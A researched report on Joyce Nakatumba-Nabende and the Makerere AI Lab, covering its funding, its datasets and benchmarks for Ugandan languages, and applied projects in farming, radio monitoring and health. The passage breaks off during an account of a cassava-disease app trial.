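# Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende on responsible AI and African-language technology

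## Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, the Makerere AI Lab and the shortage of data in African languages

Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende is a Ugandan computer scientist and senior lecturer at Makerere University in Kampala, where she heads the Makerere AI Lab, a research group in the Department of Computer Science. The lab applies machine learning to farming, health, climate and the languages of East Africa. Much of her recent work involves collecting text and recorded speech in Luganda and neighbouring languages, publishing the collections, and measuring how well AI systems learn from them. She has also been one of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI since February 2026.

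Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and many of them have very little text or transcribed speech that software can use.

### Career and posts

Nakatumba-Nabende earned her first degree at Mbarara University of Science and Technology in western Uganda, a master's at Makerere in 2006, and a doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Her doctoral research was in process mining, which uses the event records in an organisation's computer systems to reconstruct how the organisation runs. She used it to study how people and other resources behave in business processes. Her Makerere staff profile still lists business process management among her interests, alongside machine learning, natural language processing and responsible AI (AI built and used with attention to fairness, safety, privacy and accountability).

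The same profile lists three doctoral and 21 master's students under her supervision. Their theses cover cassava disease, traffic in crowded cities, breast ultrasound, sorting radio broadcasts by topic, and gender bias in Luganda-to-English translation.

Makerere's own profile lists Nakatumba-Nabende as a senior lecturer, and this report uses that rank. ARUA's *Prof. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende*, a profile from an alliance of African research universities, has "Prof." in its title but "senior lecturer" in its text.

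She also sits on the board of Data Science Africa, which runs a yearly summer school and workshop for the continent's data scientists. The fourteenth was held at Makerere in July 2026. According to Academic Medical Education's *Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende*, she co-chairs the steering committee of DS-I Africa, a health data science initiative.

### One lab, several names

The group she leads has had several names. In an interview with NextGen Cassava (2020), a crop-breeding project, it was the AIR Lab, for "Artificial Intelligence & Data Research". In a biography of her from Lacuna Fund, which pays for machine-learning datasets, it is the "Artificial Intelligence and Data Science research Lab". In March 2025 the university launched a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science (Mak-CAD), and people began to speak of a centre.

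The Makerere AI Lab, in computer science, is one of two labs through which the university's AI and data science centre works, according to Makerere University's *Makerere Launches AI and Data Science Centre to Drive Africa’s Technological Development* (2025). The other is the Marconi Machine Learning Lab in the engineering college. Nakatumba-Nabende led the effort to set up the centre and is its principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the project. Even on launch day she described its status loosely, telling the audience that "we are moving towards establishing" such a centre.

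Both names have remained in use since then. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, lists the "Makerere University Centre for Artificial Intelligence" as one of her affiliations. RENU (2026), Uganda's research and education network, calls her head of the Artificial Intelligence Lab and mentions the "Mak AI Centre" separately in the same announcement. The safest reading is that she heads the lab, the lab is one half of the centre, and people already shorten the centre's name in everyday use.

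Sources also differ slightly on the lab's age. The university dates it to 2011, under John Quinn and Ernest Mwebaze, while Wamai, writing for the university's endowment fund, puts the founding at around 2009. Both may be right about different moments, because the research began before 2011. Quinn's July 2009 talk at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, *Cops, Crops and Mobile Phones*, already described Makerere projects on disease outbreaks, traffic cameras and crop disease (Quinn, 2009). Quinn and Mwebaze have since moved to Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that builds language models.

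### What the lab does and who pays for it

Wamai describes a three-step routine that has guided the group since its founding. Researchers find a pressing local problem, match it to a suitable computational method, and connect the project with the people who stand to benefit. At the 2025 launch, Nakatumba-Nabende described the lab's purposes a little differently, as advancing AI science, training students and getting research into use.

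The researchers Wamai names include Daniel Mutembesa; Eric Peter Wairagala, who works on protecting the privacy of people whose speech or writing goes into a dataset; and Hellen Namulinda, who wants tests of language models to reflect Ugandan values instead of using Western evaluation data. Students make up a good part of the workforce. Odyek (2025) reported in *Makerere University AI research hub to tackle Uganda's devt needs* that the new centre would train 13 master's and doctoral students, and the university awarded ten scholarships at the launch.

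The original lab's first project, reading malaria slides by computer, grew into a separate Makerere AI Health Lab under Rose Nakasi. Google's grant of 1.5 million US dollars for that work is Nakasi's, although the college credits it to "the Artificial Intelligence Lab".

The clearest record of the money is Makerere University's *CoCIS @ A Glance* (2025), an overview of the computing college that gives each grant with its leader, dates and budget. These are the entries under Nakatumba-Nabende's name:

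| Project | Funder | Period | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Development Research Lab | IDRC (Canada) and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Oct 2024 – Nov 2026 | USD 574,900 |
| Data Science Without Borders | African Population and Health Research Center (Kenya) | Aug 2024 – Dec 2026 | USD 336,186 |
| Speech recognition benchmark for African languages | Gates Foundation | Mar 2024 – Mar 2025 | USD 249,400 |
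| Applied Human-Machine Intelligence in East Africa | European Union | Jan 2023 – Dec 2025 | EUR 141,142 |
| Cassava breeding | Gates Foundation | Jan 2024 – Mar 2025 | USD 85,386 |
| Sweet potato breeding | Gates Foundation | Jan 2024 – Mar 2025 | USD 48,100 |
| Crop breeding | National Agricultural Research Organisation (Uganda) | Oct 2024 – Mar 2025 | USD 19,900 |
| TWAS-UNESCO award | UNESCO | no dates given | USD 9,100 |

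The dollar grants total about 1.32 million. The largest comes from Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a programme in which Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry fund AI labs and policy work in Africa. IDRC's *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab* lists a higher figure than the college does, 1,000,000 Canadian dollars (a little over 700,000 US dollars at recent rates), over 48 months rather than 26. The college may be counting only its share of a project that also involves the engineering college, though this is a guess.

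Some support is not listed in the table. *Scientific Research Projects*, her own list, includes two Lacuna Fund grants for 2022–2023, one for drone images of crops and one for data on livestock disease, as well as Google funding for Luganda speech recognition in agriculture. She has also sat on the Lacuna Fund panel that selects language proposals for funding. She co-leads the Pathogen Economy Labs project with Andrew Katumba of the engineering college. The project builds disease-screening tools and, according to Makerere University (2026), is funded by the Ugandan government's science secretariat.

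Raising this money has been a large part of her job. At the 2025 launch, the college's principal, Tonny Oyana, said "we were worried about the lab collapsing" and credited her with finding the resources to keep it going.

### Why a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that handles human language. Its tasks include translating, sorting texts by topic or mood, checking spelling, and turning speech into text. Modern NLP systems learn these tasks from examples, and each task needs a different kind of example.

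Translation software is usually trained on a parallel corpus, a set of sentences paired with their translations. During training, the software translates a sentence, a program compares the result with the human translation, and small adjustments bring the next attempt closer. Sunbird AI's SALT corpus, for example, has 25,000 sentences translated into Luganda, Acholi, Lugbara and several other languages of the region. Text in a single language is useful too. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), a survey, mentions topic classification, sentiment analysis and spelling correction among the uses of parallel and single-language text together.

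Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. It learns from recordings with transcripts, which somebody has to type out by listening. Developers can get by with fewer transcripts if they first train a large model on a great deal of audio in many languages, often without transcripts, so that it picks up general regularities of speech. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of transcribed recordings in the language they care about. People still have to transcribe those recordings. In *Building Text and Speech Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Nakatumba-Nabende, Babirye and colleagues (2024), who assembled such material for five East African languages, call the work "expensive and tedious" because people may have to find and verify the sources by hand.

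A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable text or recorded speech from which AI systems can learn, however many people speak it. Luganda is an example. Millions of people speak it, and Nandutu and Mwebaze (2020), in *Luganda Text-to-Speech Machine*, describe it as Uganda's most spoken native language, used in both formal and informal business. Yet Google's and Microsoft's text-to-speech engines did not support it at the time. Nandutu and Mwebaze had to gather text and audio locally and build their own engine, which scored 71 percent overall in listening tests.

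A good deal of Luganda is on the radio, where talk shows and phone-ins carry much of Uganda's public discussion but usually leave no text for software to learn from. *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages* (2021) used Luganda speech gathered from Kampala stations. Sound quality was a second difficulty, because callers' voices had passed through both mobile-phone compression and FM transmission, and some of the phone-in speech was badly distorted. The system searched the audio for the sound of chosen keywords instead of transcribing it, which avoided the need for a large transcribed collection. Even so, the researchers developed the method on South African English, where annotated speech was available, and then applied it to Luganda without further tuning.

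When Sunbird AI built its Sunflower language models, the developers found that much Ugandan-language material existed only in print or as audio. *Sunflower* (2025) describes how they scanned textbooks and language guides and extracted the text with software. They also transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local station, Simba FM, using a speech recogniser they had fine-tuned on ten Ugandan languages. This is a clever way to get text from radio, though any errors the recogniser made will have gone into the training material.

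Nahabwe and colleagues describe how little African speech went into large models built elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, but only about 5.4 hours, less than one in 100,000, were in Swahili, which is widely spoken across East Africa. XLS-R, another multilingual model, was trained on 436,000 hours, of which roughly 75 were in Luganda.

Kinyarwanda, the language of neighbouring Rwanda, is an exception in the same figures. XLS-R's training data included about 2,000 hours of it, nearly all from Common Voice, a project in which volunteers read sentences aloud for public use. Common Voice's Luganda recordings also grew, from 72 hours in the release used for XLS-R to 407 in a later release used for a model called MMS. People can therefore change a language's low-resource status by recording more speech, and some languages have gained a lot of data in a few years.

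More training data makes Luganda speech recognition much more accurate, but the choice of model matters too. Nahabwe and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on increasing amounts of transcribed Luganda and measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. With one hour of training speech the rate was 98.9 percent, which makes the output useless. It fell to 30.1 percent with 50 hours and 20.5 percent with 200. Other models gained less from the same recordings, and XLS-R was still at 40.5 percent after 200 hours. Even a rate of 20.5 percent means about one error for every five words, which is a lot if a clinic or a court has to rely on the transcript.

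At the 2025 launch, Nakatumba-Nabende said that when the lab began "there were no datasets for African languages, health applications, or many other sectors". More data is available now. For the 2025 benchmark, she and her co-authors could draw on a dozen public speech collections. Makerere University's *Makerere Hosts Africa’s 2026 Data Science Gathering, Calls for Greater AI Investment* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Quinn announced Sunbird models that handle text in 67 African languages and speech in 51. The text models cover 31 of Uganda's languages, which most counts put at around 40. Coverage is a weak measure, though, because a model can support a language and still perform badly in it. Quinn told the same audience that the amount of data affects a model's quality more than anything else, and that many African languages are mainly spoken, which makes speech the next thing to work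 on.

Other resources are also in short supply. When RENU and Makerere opened a shared computing facility for Ugandan AI research in March 2026, Nakatumba-Nabende named data, computing power with storage, and skills as three things AI work needs.

### Three positions to test

Her work and public statements support three broader positions, all open to question. The first is that African languages need open datasets built by local teams. This claim would be strong if such datasets produced better systems than large companies can build from abroad. The second is that AI research should start from local problems, and the test is whether farmers, health workers and others end up using the results. The third is that African institutions must be ready to govern AI and help assess it, which depends on whether they have the money, expertise and independence to do so.

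## The case for datasets built in Uganda, and how well they work

Nakatumba-Nabende has said that the lab started with no datasets for African languages, which explains much of its later work. Without such datasets, nobody can train a system in Luganda or Acholi, or find out how badly an existing one performs. She believes that people who speak the languages should collect the data, though a company abroad could in principle do it, and that they should publish it so that the next group can build on it.

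Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues make the fullest argument for datasets built in Uganda in their 2024 paper on five East African languages. They write that translation, speech recognition and similar tasks need native speakers' knowledge, and that those speakers should help build both the datasets and the models. They cite *MasakhaNER* (2021), which presents a dataset for training software to identify names of people, places and organisations in African-language text. Nakatumba-Nabende is one of the many authors of *MasakhaNER*, so it is better evidence of a view common among African researchers than of her own.

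The strongest argument for building the datasets in Uganda is practical. Much of the material in these languages is on paper or has never been recorded, so someone has to go and collect it. Someone also has to judge whether translations are right, and a remote team would have to rely on contractors whose work it cannot check. The nine lessons at the end of the 2024 paper are mostly about this kind of collecting and checking.

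### How the team built the 2024 collection

The collection covers four Ugandan languages and Swahili. The speaker numbers below are the ones the team used.

| Language | Speakers | Sentences in that language alone | Sentences paired with English | Speech on Common Voice (recorded / checked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 7 million | 400,000 | 40,000 | 582 / 438 hours |
| Runyankore-Rukiga | 3.4 million | 40,211 | 40,000 | none |
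| Lumasaba | 1.6 million | 40,184 | 40,000 | none |
| Acholi | 1.5 million | 40,047 | 40,000 | none |
| Swahili | 98 million | 200,000 | 40,000 | 1,100 / 393 hours |

For the paired sentences, the team began with English text from Wikipedia, social media, local news sites, storybooks and human rights charters. Writers used each sentence as a prompt for a new, plainer one of 4 to 14 words, with no abbreviations or numerals, that a volunteer could easily read aloud. The team did not translate the original text directly, partly because of copyright and partly because it was too formal. Each new sentence was supposed to keep the context of the old one, but this rule was evidently loose. In the paper's example, a sentence about Ebola outbreaks being common in the Democratic Republic of Congo became one about an outbreak in Uganda.

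Translators then put the new sentences into the five languages, using an online Mozilla tool for three of them. A second person approved or rejected each translation, and a lead for each language made the final decision. Where an English word had several local equivalents, the linguists chose one based on context.

The single-language text came from novels, teachers' guides, radio transcripts, Bible translations and sentences that linguists and members of the public wrote for the project. Some contributors with little access to computers wrote by hand, and the team typed up their pages. The team gathered text in both the northern and southern dialect groups of Lumasaba.

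Volunteers recorded the speech through Common Voice, where they also check one another's recordings. The first readers in Uganda were student groups and the Association of Luganda Language Teachers, who met in person until the COVID-19 lockdown and then worked online. The team paid for their internet data and gave monthly cash rewards to the top contributors.

### What went wrong

Recruiting through universities brought in mostly young speakers. When the team noticed this, they went to the counties of the Buganda Kingdom to find people over 40, and the county chiefs organised the recruitment. A foreign contractor would probably have struggled to do the same. But local collection can still be unrepresentative if most contributors are students. Even after the county recruitment, about 38 percent of the Luganda contributors were in their twenties and under 7 percent were 50 or older, while a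 quarter gave no age.

Some people also copied sentences from existing sources to increase their pay, which lowered the quality of the text and risked breaching copyright. The team found that combining cash with public recognition drew more genuine contributors.

Volunteers on Common Voice tended to skip sentences they found hard to read, so those sentences have fewer recordings. Checkers unfamiliar with an accent could reject a good clip, even though the team wanted to capture accents. A majority vote would help only if enough people listened to each clip. In Swahili, volunteers had checked just over a third of the recorded hours.

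Licensing is the difficulty most relevant to her preference for open data. Common Voice accepts only text that its owner has released without conditions, but many writers who were willing to share their work wanted credit for it. The team built a separate recording app, Yogera, partly so that contributors could choose other terms. Data described as "open" can therefore come with different terms, and the most open terms give the least to the people who supply the language.

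### How to read the scores

Word error rate is the usual measure for speech recognition. Suppose a speaker says "the farmer sold two bags of maize" and the software writes "the farmer told bags of maize today". One word is wrong ("told"), one is missing ("two") and one is extra ("today"). Three errors against seven spoken words give a rate of 43 percent. The rate can go above 100 percent if the software adds enough extra words.

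Word error rate penalizes small mistakes heavily in Luganda, where one word can express what takes several in English. For example, *tekoze* means "has not done", and one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Researchers therefore often also report a character error rate, which counts errors by letter instead of by word.

BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, runs from 0 to 100. It calculates the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the machine's translation that also appear in a human translation, takes their geometric mean, and lowers the score if the output is too short. A correct translation in different words ("the physician came late" for "the doctor arrived late") scores badly, so a BLEU score is useful mainly for comparison with other scores on the same test sentences.

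The team's first published results came from an earlier stage of the project. In *Building Text and Speech Datasets for Low Resourced Languages*, Babirye, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues (2022) reported BLEU scores of 37 from English to Luganda and 36.8 in the other direction, with a word error rate of 33 percent for Luganda speech. In the 2024 paper the BLEU scores were 26.0 and 24.6. A harder set of test sentences could account for the whole drop, so translation did not necessarily get worse. The translation experiment used 85,120 sentence pairs, more than twice the 40,000 in the collection. The lab's older English–Luganda corpus may have supplied the rest.

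Speech recognition improved. A model adapted from English reached a word error rate of 23 percent, and XLS-R, the multilingual model described earlier, reached 12 percent after training on 113 hours of Luganda, with a character error rate of 3 percent. These are good figures, but both the training and test recordings were of people reading prepared sentences, which is much easier to recognize than conversation.

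The 12 percent also depended on text the team had collected. They added a language model, here a program that has learned from Luganda sentences which words tend to follow which, and that steers the recogniser towards likely phrases. Nahabwe and colleagues found that such a program cut XLS-R's error rate after training on 200 hours of Luganda speech from 40.5 percent to 17.4 percent. Written Luganda, which is far cheaper to gather than transcribed speech, therefore more than halved the errors. But in Bemba, a Zambian language, the same step made XLS-R worse, probably because the written text was too unlike the conversational recordings.

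In the 2024 paper, a model that sorted Luganda sentences into 14 topics scored 98 percent on a combined measure of precision and recall, which looks too high. The team had duplicated sentences in the rarer topics to even out the numbers. The order of their description suggests they did this before setting aside the test sentences. If so, the model was trained on copies of some of the sentences used to test it.

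### Radio, translation and synthetic voices

Three other projects from the same circle of researchers started from different material. With *The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus* (2022), Mukiibi, Katumba and colleagues, including Nakatumba-Nabende, released 155 hours of Luganda radio, which is closer than Common Voice to the way people talk. They wanted software that could monitor what people say on air, because many rural Ugandans are not on social media. The lab later used radio speech to track farming problems.

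SALT, a translation corpus, was a joint project of Sunbird AI and the Makerere lab that ran from October 2020 to January 2021. *Machine Translation for African Languages* (Akera, Mukiibi and colleagues, 2022), which Nakatumba-Nabende co-wrote with nine others, describes translation models trained on the corpus's five original languages: Luganda, Runyankole, Acholi, Lugbara and Ateso. The average BLEU score was 26.2 for translation into English and 19.9 for translation from English. Some of these languages had no earlier NLP data, so the alternative for them at the time was no translation system. Lower scores for translation from English are common in this field, and they matter in practice because material such as health leaflets has to be translated from English into languages like Acholi.

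The last of the three used data collected for speech recognition to build a text-to-speech model. Such models usually learn from studio recordings of one professional speaker, and Luganda had few of these. In *Building a Luganda Text-to-Speech Model From Crowdsourced Data*, which Nakatumba-Nabende co-wrote, Kagumire, Katumba and colleagues (2024) used Common Voice recordings instead. They listened to the 20 women who had contributed most and picked six with similar intonation. They then cut the silences, reduced the background noise and dropped the poorer clips, which left 19 hours of speech.

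Native speakers gave the resulting voice an average of 3.55 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.5 for an earlier Sunbird AI model also trained on Common Voice. The panel was small, with nine listeners according to the paper's summary and ten according to its main text. The 2.5 comes from Sunbird AI's own earlier publication, so different people may have rated the two voices, and the models also differ in design. Comparing results within the study is safer. Training on one speaker's recordings gave a score of 3.13, two speakers' gave 3.22 and all six gave 3.55. But more speakers also meant more hours of audio, and Kagumire and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

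### WAXAL and the question of who leads

Makerere's most recent large release is part of a much bigger project, described in *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), with about 2,340 hours of transcribed speech in 19 African languages and another 11,760 hours of untranscribed audio. Nakatumba-Nabende is one of 47 authors, many of them at Google Research. Makerere collected recordings for speech recognition in five languages and studio recordings for synthetic voices in four. Participants described pictures in their own words, and the project paid local linguists to transcribe a tenth to a sixth of the audio.

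According to Diack and colleagues, the African partners led the collection and kept full ownership of the data, while Google gave technical support. This arrangement differs from that of a Ugandan lab working with a grant and volunteers, and it reached a scale the lab had not managed alone. But the Ugandan share is fairly small. Acholi, Luganda, Lumasaba, Runyankore and Lusoga have 32 to 51 transcribed hours each, while Amharic and Tigrinya have more than 215.

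In the first version of the test data, 13 languages, including Makerere's, had some of the same speakers in both the training and the test recordings. Testing a model on voices it was trained on can raise its scores. When the team separated the speakers, average error rates rose by two to three percentage points, but nearly all of the improvement from training on WAXAL remained.

### Do large multilingual models make local datasets unnecessary?

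The main objection to this work is that large companies' models may overtake it. These companies train models on hundreds or thousands of languages at once, and the models improve every few months. If one of them learns Luganda well enough from the web, a grant for recording Luganda speakers would look like poor value.

*Sunflower*, from October 2025, has the most detailed comparison for translation. Sunbird AI took Qwen 3, an open general-purpose model from China, and trained it further on Ugandan material. This included the scanned books and radio transcripts described earlier, the Makerere translation corpus, SALT, Bible translations and large web collections. Sunbird AI then tested translation in 31 Ugandan languages using chrF, a score from 0 to 1 that works much like BLEU but compares runs of letters instead of words. In each pair of scores, the first is for translation into English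 and the second for translation out of it.

| Language | Sunflower 32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Luganda | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Runyankore | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.29 |
| Acholi | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.32 / 0.25 |
| Lumasaba | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.22 |
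| Lugbara | 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| Average of 31 languages | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.24 |

Sunflower came first in 24 of the 31 languages, but Gemini matched or beat it in the two biggest, Swahili and Luganda. Local training made the most difference in smaller languages such as Lugbara. In an example from the developers, someone asks in Acholi how to apply for a passport. Sunflower explained the procedure, while ChatGPT treated it as a question about distances. GPT-4o did much better than Sunflower on school and professional exam questions, answering 53 percent correctly in Luganda compared with Sunflower's 37 percent.

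Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are old models now, and their successors may have closed some of these gaps. In the table, Gemini, the newer of the two, scored far better than GPT-4o in Acholi, which gives some reason to expect further improvement. The test also has only 100 sentences per language, and the team that built Sunflower built it.

The comparison cannot isolate the value of the Makerere corpus either, because the developers did not train a version without it. They can show only the effect of the whole Ugandan mixture. Qwen 3's average across both directions rose from 0.19 to 0.40 after the extra training.

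*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and cleaner test for speech. It compares the errors that large multilingual speech models make on WAXAL recordings with those of models the team trained on WAXAL. One of the large models, Omnilingual ASR, covers more than 1,600 languages, and its original training included all the languages tested. The figures are word error rates, so lower is better.

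| Language | Best large model as released | Best model after training on WAXAL |
|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Runyankore | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Acholi | 51.7% | 33.1% |
| Lusoga | 61.4% | 42.8% |
| Lumasaba | 66.3% | 45.0% |

These are large gains from fewer than 51 hours of transcribed speech per language. The best model after training had 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the biggest released model had 7 billion. Olufemi and colleagues also found that training on the other languages in the collection could not replace training on the language itself. Still, an error rate of 45 percent in Lumasaba is nearly one mistake for every two words, which is too many for most uses.

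Two results weaken the case for the local data. In Lingala, a major language of the Congo basin, a released model did slightly better than every model trained on WAXAL. And when the researchers tested on recordings of people reading Luganda sentences aloud, training on WAXAL raised one model's error rate from 43.7 to 51.3 percent. The models trained on WAXAL learned from recordings of people describing pictures, and part of the gain in the table comes from testing them on the same kind of speech. The released models' original training may also have included the read-aloud test, which would inflate their scores.

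Local data and large models are partly complementary. The best Luganda recogniser in the table is a large multilingual model trained further on Ugandan recordings, and Sunflower is a Chinese model trained on Ugandan text. Makerere's volunteers also contributed to the Luganda recordings in Common Voice, which were used to train large models such as MMS. As large models improve, they may need less local data to reach a given standard, but somebody still has to supply it.

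Of all the uses of local data, testing is the one that better models are least likely to make unnecessary. Sunbird AI could compare models only in the 31 languages for which it found a professional translator. When a company announces that its model supports Lumasaba, nobody can tell how good that support is without such a test. The case for more training data now varies by language. In translation at least, general models had caught up in Luganda by 2025, so another 40,000 sentence pairs would probably do more good in Lugbara or Lumasaba than in Luganda, where the lab has collected the most data.

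## The case for AI aimed at local problems: farming, radio and health

Nakatumba-Nabende's second position is that AI research should start from local problems. At the launch of Makerere's AI centre in March 2025, she said the lab's guiding principle was "making sure our AI innovations are solving real challenges in society", Odyek reported. A year earlier, in an article for a University of Cambridge programme on AI in science, she wrote that the team starts with the user's problem, then does the technical work, and then puts a useful system into service (Nakatumba-Nabende, 2024). The last step makes this a demanding standard, because a lab can complete the first two and publish good papers without anyone outside the university using the results.

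Local researchers might need to choose which problems AI is used to solve. Cassava, for example, is a staple for many Ugandan households and suffers badly from viral diseases, but software companies in rich countries have little commercial reason to work on it.

### Why farming comes first

According to Nakatumba-Nabende's article, agriculture accounts for over 40 percent of Uganda's GDP, 80 percent of its working population and 85 percent of its exports. All three figures look too high now. Businge's *Uganda: Agriculture Sector Budget for 2025/2026* put agriculture at about 24 percent of GDP and over 65 percent of employment. Nile Post's *Agriculture Jobs Fall as Uganda's Workforce Shifts to Services Sector* reports that in June 2026 the finance minister put its share of employment much lower, at 37.1 percent, down from 40 percent a year earlier. The two employment figures probably differ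 because the lower one leaves out people who grow food mainly for themselves.

PwC's *National Budget Bulletin* reported exports of 9.3 billion US dollars, led by gold, coffee and industrial products. Coffee, the largest farm export, earned about 1.7 billion, according to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

Even on the lowest figure, more than a third of Ugandan workers are in agriculture, so her case for farming does not depend on the higher ones. Most farms rely on rain, which leaves smallholders exposed to drought and a changing climate.

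### From a radio talk show to a pest report

Government experts survey Uganda's crops about once a year, stopping roughly every 10 km along the more accessible main roads. Farmers may wait weeks or months to learn what has attacked their plants, but many talk about the problem on local radio. Pulse Lab Kampala, a UN initiative, was already developing a tool to search Ugandan broadcasts for chosen words. UN Global Pulse's *Analysing radio content* lists Makerere alongside the project. Nakatumba-Nabende won a grant to apply the idea to crop pests and disease. Grand Challenges' *Using Radio and Image Data for Surveillance* describes this as a way to get near real-time warnings.

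For *Keyword Spotter Model for Crop Pest and Disease Monitoring* (2019), Akera, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues began with 55 radio stations popular in central Uganda, only 19 of which streamed online. They saved broadcasts as five-minute clips, and three volunteers listened for farming terms. Those terms, together with words from a Luganda newspaper, made a list of 193 keywords. In one recording about the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, speakers said *kasooli* (maize) 35 times and *akasanyi* (worms) 18 times.

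More than 35 people then recorded the keywords on their own phones and laptops, and the team trained a neural network to tell ten of the words apart. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a simpler network. This task is much easier than monitoring radio, because the network was given one word at a time and chose among ten, whereas a keyword on air occurs in the middle of a conversation. Relying on online streams also excludes 36 of the 55 stations. According to *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages*, the UN system records broadcasts off the air with inexpensive receivers, which avoids this limit.

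To transcribe whole programmes, the lab needed a speech recogniser that could recognise farming words. Nakatumba-Nabende writes that, besides using the Common Voice recordings, the lab collected Luganda speech about farming with its Yogera app and got examples of farming vocabulary from smallholders in its earlier projects.

The speech recogniser built by Mukiibi and colleagues had a word error rate of 47 percent on a radio station that was not in its training data. A transcript with that many mistakes is hard to read, but a search for a topic can still work if the recogniser correctly transcribes a few important words, which speakers tend to repeat.

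Mukiibi and colleagues tested this with five COVID-19 terms, using an earlier version of the recogniser with an even higher error rate of 65 percent. It found 91 of 112 mentions and raised no false alarms in 122 clips without the words. They then adjusted the software to favour the keywords in uncertain cases. It found 98 mentions, but also wrongly detected *kolona* (corona) in six clips. They report that this raised the F-score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of mentions found, from 0.89 to 0.94. Their counts give about 0.90 and 0.91, so the adjustment barely changed the F-score.

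The same early version did much worse with women's voices. Its error rate was 70.6 percent for women and 53.5 percent for men, though the test had only 14 minutes of speech from each. The training recordings included 67.8 hours of men speaking and 7.5 hours of women.

Before a keyword match can become a pest report, somebody has to listen to the clip to learn where the caller lives and whether the problem is new. Sponsors and advertisers also influence what talk shows discuss, so a rise in mentions of a pest could reflect a sales campaign. The intended users are agricultural research institutes and policymakers, who could send experts or warn farmers. Neither Akera and colleagues nor Nakatumba-Nabende's 2024 article gives an example of a pest outbreak or food shortage that radio monitoring detected before the usual surveys.

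### Listening to an Ebola outbreak

The most complete published run of the radio system was for health. After Uganda declared an Ebola outbreak in September 2022, Nakatumba-Nabende, Mukiibi and colleagues recorded six English and Luganda stations for three months (*Machine Learning Analysis of Radio Data to Uncover Community Perceptions*, 2024). Software transcribed the recordings and a keyword search picked out passages about Ebola. Analysts then listened to hundreds of clips and noted who was speaking and what they said.

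The English recogniser had an error rate of 4.2 percent in a 20-minute test, while the Luganda recogniser's was still 47 percent on radio. The software found 84 of 89 mentions of the listed Luganda keywords, but missed *obulwadde* (disease) five times out of ten. Its F-score for these keywords therefore cannot have been higher than 0.97, although the team reports a perfect 1.0. The software is still good enough for choosing clips for people to check.

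The analysts heard callers who distrusted the Ebola vaccines, and others in the locked-down districts who were more worried about food and money than about the virus. These views come from a small group, as the analysts counted only 80 conversations with listeners, compared with 255 government adverts. Men made 76 percent of the community's contributions, but women talked more about food shortages and only women raised domestic violence. If the recogniser is still less accurate on women's voices, a search for reports of hunger will tend to miss women, who are the most likely to make them.

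The project led to a study, published two years after the outbreak began, that gave advice for future emergencies, such as using trusted local people to address fears about vaccines. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues describe no case of health officials acting on the findings, and they write that working with officials in real time is essential.

Her lung ultrasound work is at an earlier stage. *Lung Ultrasound Imaging Dataset for Accurate Detection and Localization* (Okila, Katumba and colleagues, 2025) provides scans for training software to find vertical artefacts, streaks in the image that can be a sign of lung disease. Nakatumba-Nabende and staff at Kampala hospitals co-wrote the paper. Other researchers can build a diagnostic tool from such a dataset, but hospitals would have to test the tool before using it on patients.

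### Misinformation in mixed Luganda and English

People in Uganda often switch between Luganda and English in a single message, which makes their posts difficult for software built for one language. Nabende, Kabiito and colleagues (2021) collected COVID-19 posts from Facebook and Twitter for *Misinformation detection in Luganda-English code-mixed social media text*. Nakatumba-Nabende is the last of the five authors, and the first, Peter Nabende, is a Makerere colleague. Two people labelled 1,045 posts, of which 613 contained misinformation, most often the claim that there was no COVID-19 in Uganda.

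The best model was right 78.19 percent of the time in ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into ten parts and test the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Of the Facebook posts, 76 percent were misinformation, compared with about 12 percent of the tweets. A rule that labelled every Facebook post false and every tweet true would have been right 79 percent of the time on the same data. The model was given only the words, so it was not using this rule directly, but it may have learned differences in style between the two sites, so the score is weak evidence that it could find false claims on a new platform or subject. The study produced the first labelled dataset of its kind for Luganda, but Nabende and colleagues report no trial of the model with moderators or health workers.

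### Diagnosing cassava disease from a photograph

The lab's best-documented field trial was of Adsurv, a phone app for reporting crop disease. Nakatumba-Nabende describes Adsurv as her team's work in her Cambridge article, but she did not co-write the main account of the trial, *Mobile community sensing with smallholder farmers in a developing nation* (Mutembesa, Mwebaze and colleagues, 2019).

When a farmer points a phone at a cassava leaf and taps the screen, the app identifies one of four common problems within seconds. The farmer can also upload a photograph and its location to an online map. In 2018 the project gave phones to 175 smallholders in 48 districts, who sent in more than 87,000 images over 227 days.

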